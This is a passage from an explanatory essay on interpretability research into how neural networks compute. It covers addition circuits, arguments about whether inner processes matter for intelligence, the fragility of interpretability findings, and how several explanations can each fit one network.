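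The substitute model in the Anthropic study only approximates the original, so the researchers had to check their conclusions by changing features and seeing whether the original responded as expected. They said their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark gave a different account of addition, based on three other language models. They reported that these models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like the Clock. The models may add differently, or the two accounts may describe similar mechanisms in different terms.

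### Does it matter how the answer is reached?

The philosopher Alex Grzankowski argues that the algorithm a system uses matters to anyone who wants to know whether the system is intelligent, even if it matters little to someone who only wants correct sums. In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* (2024), he criticises a well-known report by Microsoft researchers, who gave the language model GPT-4 a wide range of tasks and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. He thinks they used the wrong method, because intelligence and understanding depend on how a system arrives at its responses, and testing the responses can't establish how it did so.

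In a famous argument of this kind, Block had argued in 1981 that intelligent behaviour isn't enough for intelligence. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and replies by looking up what comes next. It could converse as well as a person, but Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster.

One can reply that no such machine could exist, because there are far too many sensible conversations to store. Good performance on new questions is therefore good evidence against a lookup table. While Nanda and colleagues' network relied on memorised sums, for example, it failed on new ones, so a purely behavioural test revealed the memorisation. But such tests are less useful once a network gets everything right, because a table with 12,769 entries is practical and would give the same answers as a network that had learned to add. Some networks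 also mix lookup with a general method, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when adding by combining a rough estimate with memorised facts about last digits.

Philosophers who equate intelligence with the ability to behave intelligently will reject Grzankowski's starting point. Those who accept it still need a theory of which inner processes count as intelligent. Tracing the two paths doesn't tell us whether a system that adds in this way understands addition, and many people who do understand it also rely on estimates and memorised facts. Grzankowski doesn't claim to have a complete theory, but he concludes that research on intelligence in these models should include studying their internals. This seems right unless behaviour is all that matters.

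### Why inner findings need behavioural tests

Some critics worry about the opposite mistake of trusting findings about internals that nobody has tested widely against behaviour. Such findings can be fragile. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that a unit in the language model BERT could seem to respond to one theme in one collection of sentences and to an unrelated theme in another, so a researcher who used only one collection would have been confident in a wrong conclusion about the unit.

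Interventions can mislead too. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed in 2023 that patching activations can change a model's output as expected by turning on a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. The output then seems to confirm a mistaken account of how the model works. Testing the account on many kinds of input, including some chosen to make it fail, makes such mistakes more likely to show up.

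Researchers can also learn from behavioural work what an account of the internals has to explain. Ku and colleagues describe experiments in which GPT-4 correctly counted the letters in a list 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in written text. Thomas McCoy and colleagues had predicted this kind of effect from the fact that such models learn by predicting text. Any account of the model's counting mechanism that treated 29 and 30 alike would be wrong or incomplete, however well it fitted the activations.

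Outsiders can study many leading models only through their behaviour, because the companies that build them don't release the weights. Psychological experiments can still suggest hypotheses about how these models work. Models that accept images can easily spot an object that differs from all the others in one obvious way. They do worse at finding a particular combination of features among many objects, and when they describe several objects they sometimes attach one object's colour to another's shape. People make similar mistakes when they have to take in many things at once, so Ku and colleagues infer that these models process the objects in parallel. As with Townsend's serial and parallel processes, a different mechanism might produce the same errors, but someone with access to the weights would know what to look for.

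### More than one explanation

Even with access to a network's internals and good behavioural tests, researchers might still find that several algorithms fit. A standard way to test a proposed algorithm is to copy part of the network's state from one run into another. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm adds the first two and then the third. For 2, 3 and 4, the subtotal is 5 and the answer is 9. For 1, 1 and 5, the subtotal is 2. If the proposal is correct, copying the state thought to represent the subtotal from the second run into the first should change the first run's answer to 2 + 4 = 6.

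To do this, they need a rule for finding the subtotal among the activations. Most researchers consider only linear rules, which amount to weighted sums. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), by Denis Sutter and colleagues, proves that without this restriction, and under certain assumptions, a flexible enough rule can match any network to any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues also matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence. The match passed every swapping test, although the untrained models couldn't do the task.

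The problem resembles the one with the stone that seemed to multiply, since in both cases the matching rule performs the computation. Allowing only linear rules makes the test much harder to pass, but this restriction is justified only if networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues conclude that swapping tests mean little without some assumption about how networks encode information. This is a linking assumption like those in brain imaging, and it is needed even with complete access to the network.

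Maxime Méloux and colleagues found a similar problem in very small networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), they trained networks on simple logical functions such as exclusive-or, which let them check every candidate explanation. Several circuits, or subsets of a network's connections, could each reproduce the network's behaviour. A single circuit could also have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the swapping tests. They suggest that researchers might not need a unique explanation if the one they have lets them predict and control the network.

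Ayonrinde and Jaburi think there is a unique explanation to find. They say an explanation is faithful only if it matches the network's activations at every layer, which is a stricter standard than reproducing the outputs and would rule out some of Méloux and colleagues' rival circuits. They add that it would be close to a miracle if an explanation predicted the activations throughout a network and was still badly wrong. This is a good reason to think that such an explanation is roughly right, but it doesn't show that the explanation is unique, because two accounts could predict the same activations equally well, and the argument would then favor neither. They also accept that how good an explanation is depends on how precise people want it to be.

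Their example of a faithful explanation is Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition, which described the neurons in terms of products of sines and cosines. The account fitted the activations well and passed its intervention tests, but later work revised part of it. According to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, first-layer neurons are better described as adding a wave that depends on one number to a wave that depends on the other, and products become necessary only in later layers. The removal experiments had tested whether the network needed its five frequencies, but they could not show how the neurons combined them.
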